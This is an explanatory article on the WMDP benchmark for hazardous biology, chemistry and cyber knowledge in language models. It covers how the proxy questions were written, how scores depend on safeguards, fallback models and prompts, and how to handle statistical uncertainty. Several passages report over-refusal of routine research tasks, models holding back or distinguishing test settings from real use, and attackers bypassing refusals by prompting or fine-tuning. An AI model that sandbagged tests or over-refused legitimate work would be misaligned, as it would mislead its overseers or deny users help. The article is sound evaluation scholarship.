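# Testing language models for dangerous knowledge: the WMDP benchmark and what its scores can show

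## What dangerous-knowledge tests measure and who uses them

A dangerous-knowledge benchmark is a set of questions for estimating how much a language model knows that would help someone cause mass harm with biology, chemistry or computers. The best known public one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions stand in for others that are too dangerous to publish. AI companies report WMDP scores when they release models, and researchers use the same questions to check whether they have removed hazardous knowledge from a model.

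Judging a model's safety from its score on such a test is harder than it looks, partly because people use "dangerous" for several different properties, and the test measures only one of them.

### How developers build and test a language model

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections in an artificial neural network. An algorithm sets these weights during training by comparing the model's predictions with real text and adjusting the weights to reduce the error.

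A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes developers feeding a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The examples come from across the internet, so unless developers filter them, they include virology papers and accounts of old software flaws. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions, writes better code or declines certain requests. A model therefore typically learns the facts before it learns to refuse, and learning to refuse does not necessarily erase them.

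A model's dangerous knowledge matters more when its weights are open. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers and gives people access through a website or a programming interface, so it can add filters and watch for misuse. It can then argue that these safeguards keep users from getting the dangerous knowledge. That argument is much weaker for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run privately and alter. In his notes for the think tank CNAS on a US government order, Paul Scharre (2023) pointed out that a model may cost tens of millions of dollars to train but only a few hundred to modify, and that modifying it can easily undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous tasks.

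A benchmark is a standardised test. Every model answers the same questions and is marked the same way, so evaluators can compare models with each other or with human experts. Blind guessing on four-choice questions earns about 25%, the chance level, so a score of 30% is little better than guessing.

### Knowledge, ability, willingness and uplift

An evaluator could test a model on a harmless subject such as home brewing by asking why a bottled batch of beer has no bubbles and offering four explanations: the brewer forgot to add a little sugar at bottling, used the wrong shape of glass, bought a dark malt, or labelled the bottles late. A model that reliably picks the sugar explanation has some brewing *knowledge*.

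An evaluator could instead give the model a recipe, a budget and a daily temperature log, and ask it to manage a batch from raw grain to finished drink over four weeks. The model would have to put the steps in order, notice on day five that fermentation has stalled, work out why and change the plan. This takes *ability*, which a model could lack even if it got every quiz question right.

*Willingness* is also a separate property. If a supermarket fine-tunes the same model to decline questions about alcohol, the model will politely refuse to tell a customer why their beer is flat, even though the explanation is still in its weights.

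Measuring *uplift* requires human participants. For example, fifty beginners could brew beer with the model's help and fifty more with a library book and a search engine, and a panel could taste the results. If the beer is equally good, the model added nothing beyond the book and search engine, however well it did on the quiz. Uplift also depends on the user's skill, since a professional brewer gains little from advice that would greatly help a beginner.

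WMDP and similar tests measure what a model knows. Reflection AI's evaluators ran the chemistry part of WMDP for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the release of the open-weight model Beam. The report cautions that the result does not establish whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation or could apply its knowledge to a task with many steps.

Beam's results show that a model can rank high on one of these properties and low on another. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, the highest of 13 open-weight models, although the top five were within one percentage point of each other. It ranked eleventh on each of two multi-step computer tasks in biology. Each task used only ten DNA sequences, so the rankings are rough, but nobody could have predicted them from the knowledge score. In a separate test of refusals,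 Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk biology requests, the second-highest rate among the models.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows an even sharper split between knowledge and willingness. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, tested variants of OpenAI's model that shared one checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) but had different safeguards. Four variants scored between about 59% and 62% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard laboratory questions with an expert baseline of 21.6%. On a separate task that called for hazardous help, the variant without safeguards refused no requests, an early variant with its outer filters switched off refused 2.1%, and the variants with full production safeguards refused all of them. SecureBio excluded refusals from the knowledge scores, so those scores reflect only the questions the model answered,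 not the help an ordinary user could get.

A model's willingness to help is hard to summarize in one number, because a good refusal policy has to let legitimate work through. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026) paired 61 routine research tasks with 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. A high refusal rate may therefore show only that a model tends to refuse biology tasks, whether or not they are hazardous.

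Uplift is the most expensive of these properties to measure, and the closest to what people fear. Reflection AI gave ten people without a science background access to Beam and ten others access to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and asked each person to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory project within five hours. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The trial had no group working without a model, so it provides little direct evidence of what either model adds to a search engine, though with so many scores of zero, any uplift was probably small. Even a sound written plan would not have shown that its writer could carry it out. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, compare a model's instructions to a recipe book, which cannot by itself turn a reader into a top chef. Laboratory work also needs tacit knowledge,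 the practical know-how that is hard to learn from text alone.

### Why researchers built a public test

In 2023 governments began to treat chemical, biological and cyber misuse of AI as a security problem. The UK government judged in a report at the time that the most advanced AI would almost certainly keep lowering the barriers for less sophisticated attackers (quoted in a letter from US senators, Senator Reed's office, 2024). Governments worried less about states with weapons programmes than about people who had previously lacked the expertise.

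President Biden made that worry part of US policy with an order on 30 October 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) covered models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or by enabling powerful cyberattacks. It covered such models even if they had safeguards against these uses. Companies developing them had to give the government the results of their safety testing, including tests of whether a model lowered the barrier to biological weapons. The order also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, naming cybersecurity and biosecurity. There was not yet an agreed way to measure these capabilities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by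 then the testing no longer depended on it.

Developers had tests in 2023 but kept most of the details private, partly for the good reason that a list of truly dangerous questions is itself a hazard. Li and colleagues objected that these tests were narrow and that outsiders could not use them. A developer might check whether a model could help build one biological weapon from start to finish, but a model that failed could still be useful to an attacker who took another route. And a university researcher who thought of a way to make models safer had no shared test to show that it worked.

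That second complaint mattered because Li and colleagues favoured a particular remedy, unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Attackers can often use prompts to get around a model's refusals, and they can fine-tune a model to restore knowledge that developers filtered from its pretraining data. If unlearning works, a user who gets past the refusals still can't obtain the removed knowledge. Li and colleagues proposed it mainly for closed-weight models, which the company can alter before anyone uses them. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety led the project with the data company Scale AI. Its announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, lists two uses for the questions, estimating hazardous knowledge and measuring how well an unlearning method has removed it. Writing the questions cost more than $200,000.

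Once test questions are published online, they can end up in training data, and a model may then score well because it has already seen them. In an interview for FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, gave this as a reason for governments to have unpublished tests. The field now uses both published and unpublished tests.

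### Who uses the tests now

Developers are the most visible users, and they rarely rely on WMDP alone. Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) classifies WMDP's biology and chemistry questions as tests of "hazardous-knowledge recall". Other tests in the suite require the model to find a planted error in a laboratory procedure or write a long plan. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists WMDP among several knowledge tests and has a separate category for designing experiments. WMDP is among the simplest tests in both reports.

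Government institutes have moved towards tests that they control and tasks that models must carry out. The US institute at NIST, formerly the AI Safety Institute and now called CAISI, worked with Scale on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. Scale ran about 30 models on it. According to FedScoop, the models were right about half the time and usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. For cybersecurity, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the British and American institutes' use of a benchmark in which a model must develop a working attack from a given software flaw. The White House has since settled on a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary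 tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

European law goes further and requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess biological dangers, but gives them considerable freedom in how they do so. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, regulators struggle to compare the results because providers use different methods, baselines and ways of reporting.

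Independent evaluators supply tests as well as run them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's benchmarks in documents about their models or their risk policies. Yet SecureBio calls it an open question how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the gap between the two. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks in these benchmarks no longer give evaluators new information.

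Unlike other users of the benchmark, unlearning researchers want a low score. They try to alter a model so that its WMDP accuracy falls towards 25% while its results on general tests hold steady.

### From a score to a judgement about safety

A high score does not by itself show that a model is dangerous. Li and colleagues said from the start that a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them in the sequence needed to make a weapon. The model may also have used cues in the wording of the answers, its safeguards may hold, or its help may add nothing to what a determined person would find anyway.

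A low score can make a model look safer than it is. Li and colleagues wrote that a model that does badly on WMDP likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, but a low score can have other causes. On three of its four biology knowledge tests, Reflection AI marked refusals as wrong answers, so a model that declined every question would have appeared to lack the knowledge. A model may also hold back during a test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. Knowledge that seems to be gone after unlearning may also return with a little further training. Developers who hope to release a model, and researchers who hope to show that unlearning works, have an incentive to take a low score at face value.

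## How WMDP was written without publishing the dangerous facts

The most informative questions about hazardous knowledge concern the facts an attacker most needs, but publishing those questions with an answer key would also publish the facts. Li and colleagues instead wrote questions about closely related knowledge, assuming that a model that knows one usually knows the other. The less often this is true, the less WMDP scores show about whether a model knows the dangerous facts.

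The team sorted knowledge in each field into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general knowledge, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malicious software. The highest is information that would directly help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid. WMDP's questions come from the level in between, which includes expert virology and the skills people learn before they look for flaws in software.

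### Starting from the steps of an attack

Before writing questions, the team drew up a threat model for each field, describing the steps an attacker would have to take and where a language model might help.

In biology, the attacker starts by planning, then repeats the usual bioengineering cycle of designing an agent, building it, testing it and learning from the results. The last step is release. Li and colleagues concentrated on agents that could spread and cause a pandemic, because they expected most of the new risk to come from advances that make such agents easier to obtain or modify. Some questions also cover anthrax and other lethal agents that do not spread between people.

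The questions cover these steps unevenly, partly on purpose. Questions about past weapons programmes and published research on enhanced pathogens relate to planning, and others relate to building or testing. The team named no category specifically for design. For release, they relied on the historical questions and added nothing about pandemic agents, because they considered that information too sensitive. A biology score is therefore little evidence of what a model knows about release, the step at which people would be harmed.

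Li and colleagues gave three reasons to test for dangerous knowledge, even though attackers may find it harder to get materials and equipment. Laboratory automation, outsourcing and community laboratories may reduce those obstacles. Some knowledge also helps people get around them, and knowing about a more dangerous agent raises the expected damage even if the obstacles remain. These are good reasons to test knowledge, but an evaluator can't use them to determine how much risk a given score represents.

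The cybersecurity threat model has four stages. An attacker gathers information about a target, finds a flaw and builds a tool to exploit it, launches the attack, and then keeps control of the machine without anyone noticing. The team put most of its effort into the second stage, which it calls weaponization and vulnerability discovery. This stage is often the hardest and can take years against a valuable target. But once someone has packaged the resulting tool, people with far less skill can use it.

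In the first release, 1,455 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions (65%) belonged to the second stage, and only 21 concerned gathering information. Many of the questions require the model to interpret code or a record of network traffic, so this part of WMDP tests reading skill as well as memory.

The chemistry threat model covers buying ingredients, then making, purifying, checking, transporting and using a substance. An attacker would have to do most of this outside a regulated laboratory, so the questions include ways of working without one. But the largest category, with 130 of the original 412 questions, is general knowledge about the substances.

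The table gives the make-up of the set when Li and colleagues released it in March 2024 and after they revised it in April.

| Field | First release | Revised set | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 | Dual-use virology; bioweapons and bioterrorism; reverse genetics (reconstructing viruses); enhanced pathogens; viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells); expanding access |
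| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 | Background knowledge; reconnaissance; weaponization and vulnerability discovery; exploitation; post-exploitation |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 | General knowledge; synthesis; sourcing; purification; analysis; deployment; avoiding detection; miscellaneous |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 | |

Cybersecurity makes up 54% of the revised set and chemistry only 11%, so an average over all the questions mostly reflects cybersecurity. On the first release, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 81.6% in biology, 59.7% in chemistry and 51.8% in cybersecurity. Pooling the questions would give about 63% and hide how much better the model did in biology. Scores for single categories can be too imprecise to use. The purification category, for example, had just 20 questions, so each was worth five percentage points.

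### Asking about a secret without giving it away

Li and colleagues used three kinds of proxy question, which they call precursors, neighbours and components. They couldn't put the dangerous facts themselves in the benchmark, because anyone who read it would then learn them.

The examiners could ask about a *precursor*, something magicians normally learn before the secret, such as how to direct an audience's attention. They could ask about a *neighbour*, perhaps an older vanishing act whose method is in library books. Or they could ask about a *component*. If the act depends on a mirror, a trapdoor and a flash of light, they can ask how stage mirrors work without revealing that the act uses one.

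In biology, the team treated published research on enhancing pathogens as a precursor to developing new viruses. Chemistry topics such as synthesis contain both mild and very sensitive questions, so the writers looked for questions closely related to the very sensitive ones but slightly less sensitive. A cyberweapon has components, such as a way to infect a machine and a trigger, and the writers chose those that people use mainly for attack.

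WMDP's developers preferred to test offensive knowledge because they wanted other researchers to use the benchmark for unlearning. Removing defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, could make a model less useful to the people who prevent accidents and attacks.

Each kind of proxy relies on a tendency for people who know the related material to also know the secret, and the reverse, but this can fail. One applicant may have read every library book on mirrors and trapdoors and still not know how the act combines them. Another may have heard the secret from the magician's assistant and know almost nothing else about magic.

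The well-read applicant is like a model that has a high WMDP score but could not help an attacker, a possibility Li and colleagues allow for. The assistant's friend is a counterexample to their stronger claim that a model with a low score likely lacks the dangerous knowledge. A model trained on a broad sample of the internet probably won't have the most dangerous facts without the more common ones around them. But a weak model could if someone fine-tuned it on a small collection of hazardous documents.

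### Writing, checking and removing questions

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. For biology, they worked from papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, which means much of the information was already in print. The original 4,157 questions cost more than $200,000 in total, or at least $48 each.

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. The team then screened the questions separately for sensitive content and immediately excluded any that experts flagged as sensitive under their own models of the risk. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged whether each question in those fields revealed sensitive information.

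Finally, outside lawyers helped the team assess the set against US export controls. These rules can apply to technical information as well as physical goods, and putting it online makes it available abroad. The review covered the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which deal with military items, and the Export Administration Regulations, which include technology with both civilian and military uses.

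This process did not catch everything. Three days after the paper appeared, Li and colleagues fixed a problem with how they had randomised the order of answers in the cybersecurity questions, which an outside reader, Timothée Chauvin, had helped them find. A larger revision on 23 April cut the total from 4,157 questions to 3,668. The team removed some cybersecurity questions whose length made it awkward to test models in batches. They also removed some biology questions because the knowledge had too little potential for misuse, and credited people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI for pointing this out. The same revision fixed faults in formatting and text encoding.

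Biology lost 247 questions, about one in six. If the team removed most of them for being too harmless, the original checks had let through many ordinary biology questions, and a model could have raised its score by answering them without knowing anything hazardous. Cybersecurity lost 238 questions and chemistry lost four, and the team gave no separate reason for these removals. Scores from before and after the revision are not strictly comparable, because the models answered different sets of questions.

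### The 122 questions held back

During the screening, Li and colleagues found 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information. They kept these out of WMDP and used them as a private test of whether the public questions work as proxies. If they do, a model's score on the public biology questions should be a good guide to its score on the private ones.

The first version of the paper reported this comparison for two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B, before and after unlearning. The revised version reported it only for Zephyr-7B. On the public biology questions, unlearning cut Zephyr's score from 65.5% to 29.3% and Yi's from 76.3% to 30.9%, both not far above chance. Each model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

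How close is "similar"? The team showed the private scores in a chart without printing the figures, and a test of 122 questions could not have given a precise answer anyway. If a model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly and the test has $n$ questions, the standard error of its score is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 65.5% on 122 questions has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 8 points either side. A model could therefore know noticeably less of the private material than of the public material without the comparison revealing it. The check is much better at detecting large changes. Zephyr's score on the public questions fell by 36 points, and chance could not plausibly explain a similar fall on the private ones.

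Similar scores also don't show that two tests measure the same thing. Before unlearning, Zephyr scored 65.3% on the college biology questions in MMLU, a widely used exam covering many academic subjects. Its WMDP biology score was almost the same, even though college biology questions are not a test of weapons knowledge.

Unlearning gives better evidence, because it sharply lowered Zephyr's scores on both WMDP and the private questions while barely changing its college biology score, which went from 65.3% to 64.6%. So the private questions have something in common with WMDP that they don't share with college biology. But Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions also fell, from 52.4% to 22.9%. What WMDP and the private questions share may just be virology, in which case an ordinary virology exam would have been about as good a guide to the private questions as WMDP.

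The text used for the unlearning raises another doubt. The team did not train on the test questions, but they identified what to remove using text that included the source papers for the public biology questions. They wrote the private questions through the same process and may have drawn on some of the same papers. If so, the private score could have fallen because the method suppressed what those papers contain, and the fall would be weaker evidence that removing safer knowledge also removes more dangerous knowledge that the model learned elsewhere.

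Shared authorship causes a similar problem for the scores before unlearning. If the writers tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, for example, they probably did so in both sets. A model that learned this shortcut would do well on both, and the close agreement between the scores would partly reflect the writers' habits.

The private questions are also a limited sample of the real hazard. Reviewers rejected them from a set the team had intended to publish, so they may be milder than what an expert would write for a test meant to stay secret. All 122 are about biology, and the team reported no such check for chemistry or cybersecurity, where the link between the proxies and the more dangerous knowledge rests on expert judgement.

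Li and colleagues compared answers to two sets of multiple-choice questions, neither of which involved using the knowledge. That comparison is not enough to support their claim to have shown that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use.

A stronger check would need about 600 private questions to reduce the standard error to two percentage points. It would also need many more models, including some that are good at biology but lack hazardous knowledge, perhaps because their developers filtered it out of the training data. The evaluators could then see whether WMDP predicts the private scores better than a standard virology exam does.

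### Choosing between public and private questions

Anyone writing a dangerous-knowledge test has to decide who will see the questions. If the questions are public, outsiders can look for mistakes and repeat a developer's results. In WMDP's first two months, outsiders helped find faults that the original reviewers had missed. Publishing the questions also gives researchers a shared test for unlearning methods.

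With a private set of questions, evaluators can test for the dangerous facts directly, instead of assuming that a model that lacks the neighbouring facts also lacks the dangerous ones. Private questions are also less likely to end up in training data. WMDP has little protection against this because its questions are public and have not changed since 27 April 2024, according to the Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

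When test questions are private, outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. They cannot tell whether a low score reflects a safe model or a badly written test, and a developer that writes its own secret test has an interest in the result. Private questions also need protection, because a file of dangerous questions with expert-checked answers would be useful to an attacker. Evaluators who test a closed-weight model on the developer's servers have to send the questions there.

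Publishing proxy questions also carries some risk. Li and colleagues acknowledged that WMDP might inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use. Their reviewers judged the questions one at a time, but a large collection can reveal which parts of an enormous scientific literature experts consider relevant to weapons, even if no single question does. The screening reduced this risk, although it is hard to say by how much.

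When Li and colleagues first released WMDP, anyone could download the questions, but researchers had to fill out a separate form to request the collection of biology papers for unlearning. The team later listed that collection on Hugging Face.

The 122 withheld questions suggest another compromise. A trusted institute could hold a larger private set, test every important new model on both the private and public questions, and publish the two scores. Outsiders could then see whether the public questions remained a good proxy for dangerous knowledge as models improved. If a model did much better on the public questions, it might have seen them during training, or it might know the surrounding science without the dangerous details. The institute would have to investigate to find out which.

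## Running the test and scoring the answers

To run WMDP, an evaluator sends a model one question at a time, records whether it picks A, B, C or D, and calculates the percentage it got right. The evaluator first has to decide which version of the model to test, how to read its answers and what to do when it refuses. Careful evaluators who make different choices can report very different scores for nominally the same model.

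### Choosing which version to test

Companies usually protect a model with refusal training, which changes its weights, and with filters, separate programs that block hazardous requests or answers. An evaluator can test the public product with both protections in place, or ask the developer to switch off the filters. Some evaluators also get a version without filters or trained refusals, which SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls "railfree" or "helpful-only".

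SecureBio tested all three kinds in its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra. The table shows how often each version refused the hazardous task.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Filters | Refusal training | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product, in three configurations | On | Yes | 100% |
| Early version with filters off | Off | Yes | 2.1% |
| Updated version with filters off | Off | Yes | 100% |
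| Railfree | Off | No | 0% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request on this task even with their filters off, so the early version's 2.1% refusal rate was a large drop. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request, and released the model to the public on 17 November.

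An evaluator who tested only the public product would have missed the problem, because the filters blocked every request both before and after the update. The problem still mattered because attackers sometimes get past filters, and developers may switch them off for trusted customers. In either case, the model's own refusals become the main protection.

The early version was a little more cautious than the 2.1% suggests. It sometimes replaced the hazardous part of a request with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio warns that this help could still transfer to the hazardous version of the task.

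The choice of version can also determine whether an evaluator sees an ability. SecureBio gave a similar task to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The version that OpenAI planned to launch refused outright, even with its filters off, while the railfree version achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded. An evaluator with only the launch version could not have told whether the model was able to do the task.

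WMDP is meant to measure knowledge, so the railfree version is usually the best one to test. It is also the realistic choice for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can easily undo the refusal training. The public product is the right version for testing what an ordinary user can get. Evaluators need to say which version they used. For example, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that its results come from models with their cyber safeguards disabled and do not reflect performance in public use.

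A score for a public product also needs a date, because companies adjust the filters after release without changing the product's name. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of a set of harmless and borderline biology prompts on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% of the same prompts a week later.

### When a different model answers

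Some products pass a hazardous request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it had set the filters to catch most requests about biology and chemistry. An evaluator who ran WMDP's biology questions on Fable 5 that month could have gotten a score that mostly measured Opus 4.8.

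Anthropic told users when the switch happened, but an evaluator running thousands of questions through a program could easily miss it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log and left no sign of it in the answer. Evaluators who used the model through its programming interface got a refusal by default, but could choose to have Opus 4.8 try the question instead.

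The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 had refused. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8, the weaker model, had therefore supplied about two fifths of the correct answers in the higher score. The same change lowered Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of its tasks triggered the filters. A broad average can therefore look sound even when refusals have made the biology score within it nearly meaningless.

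Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with the safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of customers. Comparing the two models can show how the filters affect a score. R&D World reports that Mythos 5 scored 88.0 on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, against 84.3 for Fable 5, which ran into a safety refusal on 20.9% of its trials. If all those trials had counted as failures, Fable 5 could not have scored above 79.1, so some must have succeeded, presumably because Opus 4.8 took over.

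Anthropic later loosened the biology filters, but it still sent requests it considered dual-use, including those about virology and toxicology, to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Many of WMDP's biology questions are about virology, so an evaluator would still have to check which model had answered each one.

Fable 5 also posed a problem for evaluators with private questions, because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a private test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its official evaluation on those terms. Evaluators with secret questions about dangerous knowledge would have even more reason to hesitate.

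### Two ways to read an answer

A language model predicts the next piece of text, called a token, by assigning a probability to each candidate. Li and colleagues' software showed the model a question with its four options, compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D, and recorded the most likely letter as the model's answer.

Suppose an evaluator asks the supermarket's model, the one trained to decline questions about alcohol, why a bottled beer has no bubbles. The right answer is option B, that the brewer forgot the sugar. The model might give a 60% probability to the word "Sorry", 20% to B and 5% to each of the other letters. With the method Li and colleagues used, the evaluator would ignore "Sorry" and record B, the most probable letter. If the evaluator let the model write a reply instead, it would probably refuse politely.

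Scoring the answer letter to which a model assigns the highest probability can reveal knowledge that the model would refuse to share. The method is also fast, and in principle it gives the same result every time. But the evaluator needs access to the probabilities, which are easy to get from an open-weight model and often unavailable from a closed one. The method also doesn't let the model work through a question before answering. This matters little for questions about facts, but much more for the many WMDP cybersecurity questions that involve interpreting code.

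A model may also pick one letter more often than the others, whatever the question. If it picks A most often, it will score well on a test where A is correct too often. Evaluators therefore shuffle the options so that each letter is correct about equally often. This bias is why the early fault in the order of WMDP's cybersecurity answers needed fixing.

Evaluators can instead let the model reason in writing before it gives a letter. This is closer to how people use current models, and it usually helps with questions that take several steps. It also takes more computation, and the model may reach its length limit before it answers or state its choice in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. The program would then mark the answer wrong, though the model might have been able to answer correctly. Written answers usually vary from run to run, so evaluators ask each question several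 times and average the results.

The test setup includes how much reasoning the evaluator allows. SecureBio ran its knowledge tests on GPT-5.5 in April 2026 at a very high reasoning setting. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes runs at the maximum setting, with answers of up to 128,000 tokens. Scores from either setup are hard to compare with scores from tests where the model answers with only a single letter.

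### How the prompt and the software change a score

A model's answers can change with details that a human candidate would ignore, such as the wording of the instructions or the layout of the options. Li and colleagues therefore used a standard program, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, to give every model the questions in the same format. They gave no worked examples, a setup called zero-shot.

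Many evaluators put a few solved questions at the start of the prompt to show the model the expected answer format. This helps most with a pretrained model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions, which may otherwise continue the text with a fifth option or another question. The examples should come from outside the scored set. Their correct answers should be spread across the letters, because the model may copy a pattern in them.

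A "harness" is any software that runs a model through a test. For multi-step tasks, it includes the tools the model can use. Changing the harness can affect a score as much as changing the model. R&D World reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench rose from 74.6 to 82.7 when Anthropic switched harnesses. The effect may be much smaller for plain questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% on a SecureBio test of rare biological knowledge with or without OpenAI's Codex software.

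The harness can also change how often a model refuses. LatchBio, a biology software company, ran Claude Fable 5.1 on one of its benchmarks in two harnesses, and the model refused 49.3% of the time in one and 16.8% in the other. On most of the company's tests, Claude Opus 5 refused more often in the harness where Fable 5.1 had refused less, so an evaluator cannot assume that a harness that reduces refusals in one model will do so in another.

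Using one fixed format makes comparisons between models fair, but a particular model may score lower than it could in another format. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, unless the evaluator has put real effort into elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. For WMDP, this would mean at least trying several prompts and allowing the model to reason.

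Trying many prompts and reporting the best score biases the result upward, because the best-scoring prompt will have done well partly by luck. An evaluator can avoid this by using half of the questions to choose the prompt and reporting the score on the other half.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Because blind guessing earns about 25%, raw scores exaggerate how much a weak model knows. The usual correction assumes that a model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected accuracy is then

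$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

Solving for $k$ gives the score corrected for guessing:

$$k = \frac{p - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

Li and colleagues' main results show why this correction is useful. On the revised biology questions, Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% before unlearning and 31.2% afterwards, a drop of about half. The corrected scores are 52% and 8%, so the model lost about five sixths of the knowledge that the test had detected.

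The correction crudely assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options. But a model might rule out two absurd options and guess between the others. If it did this on every question, it would score 50%, or 33% after the correction, even though it wasn't sure of any answer. A model can also hold false beliefs that lead it to the wrong option, and its corrected score could then fall below zero. The corrected score is best read as how far the raw score lies between chance and perfect, and evaluators should publish both.

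### How much of the score is chance

Even a corrected score depends on which questions happened to be on the test. The standard error used earlier for the 122 private questions, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, measures this uncertainty. After unlearning, Zephyr scored 31.2% on the 1,273 revised biology questions, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that on either side, from 28.7% to 33.7%, so the score was still above the 25% expected from blind guessing. Zephyr got about 397 questions right, compared with about 318 expected from guessing. People sometimes call a result like this "near random", which fairly describes its size but could lead a reader to think that no knowledge was left.

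The same score would be less convincing on a shorter test. On WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, a score of 31.2% would have an interval of ± 4.5 points, so its lower end would be less than two points above chance. Correcting for guessing widens these intervals by a third, because it stretches the 25–100% range to 0–100%. Zephyr's corrected score of 8% could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 12%.

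Some published error figures leave out this uncertainty. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions. The formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points for a test of that length. The 0.3 is too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, and presumably describes how much the average varied over SecureBio's repeated runs. More runs help estimate a model's score on those 322 questions more precisely, but they help much less in estimating how it would do on a new set. This matters because the evaluator usually cares about the subject as a whole.

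When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator can compare them more precisely than the separate intervals suggest. Both face the same easy and hard questions, so what matters is the questions on which they differ. Suppose model X gets $b$ questions right that model Y gets wrong, and Y gets $c$ right that X gets wrong. The difference between their scores is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

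$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If $b$ is 60 and $c$ is 40 on the 1,273 biology questions, X leads by 1.6 points with a standard error of 0.8, which is just enough to suggest a real difference. If both scores were around 65% and the evaluator treated the two runs as unrelated, the standard error would be 1.9 points and the lead would look like noise. Researchers need each model's answer to every question to do the first calculation, and most reports give only totals.

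None of these formulas accounts for a poor prompt, a filter that swaps in another model, or a question that gives away its own answer. Adding more questions reduces the standard error but doesn't fix these problems.

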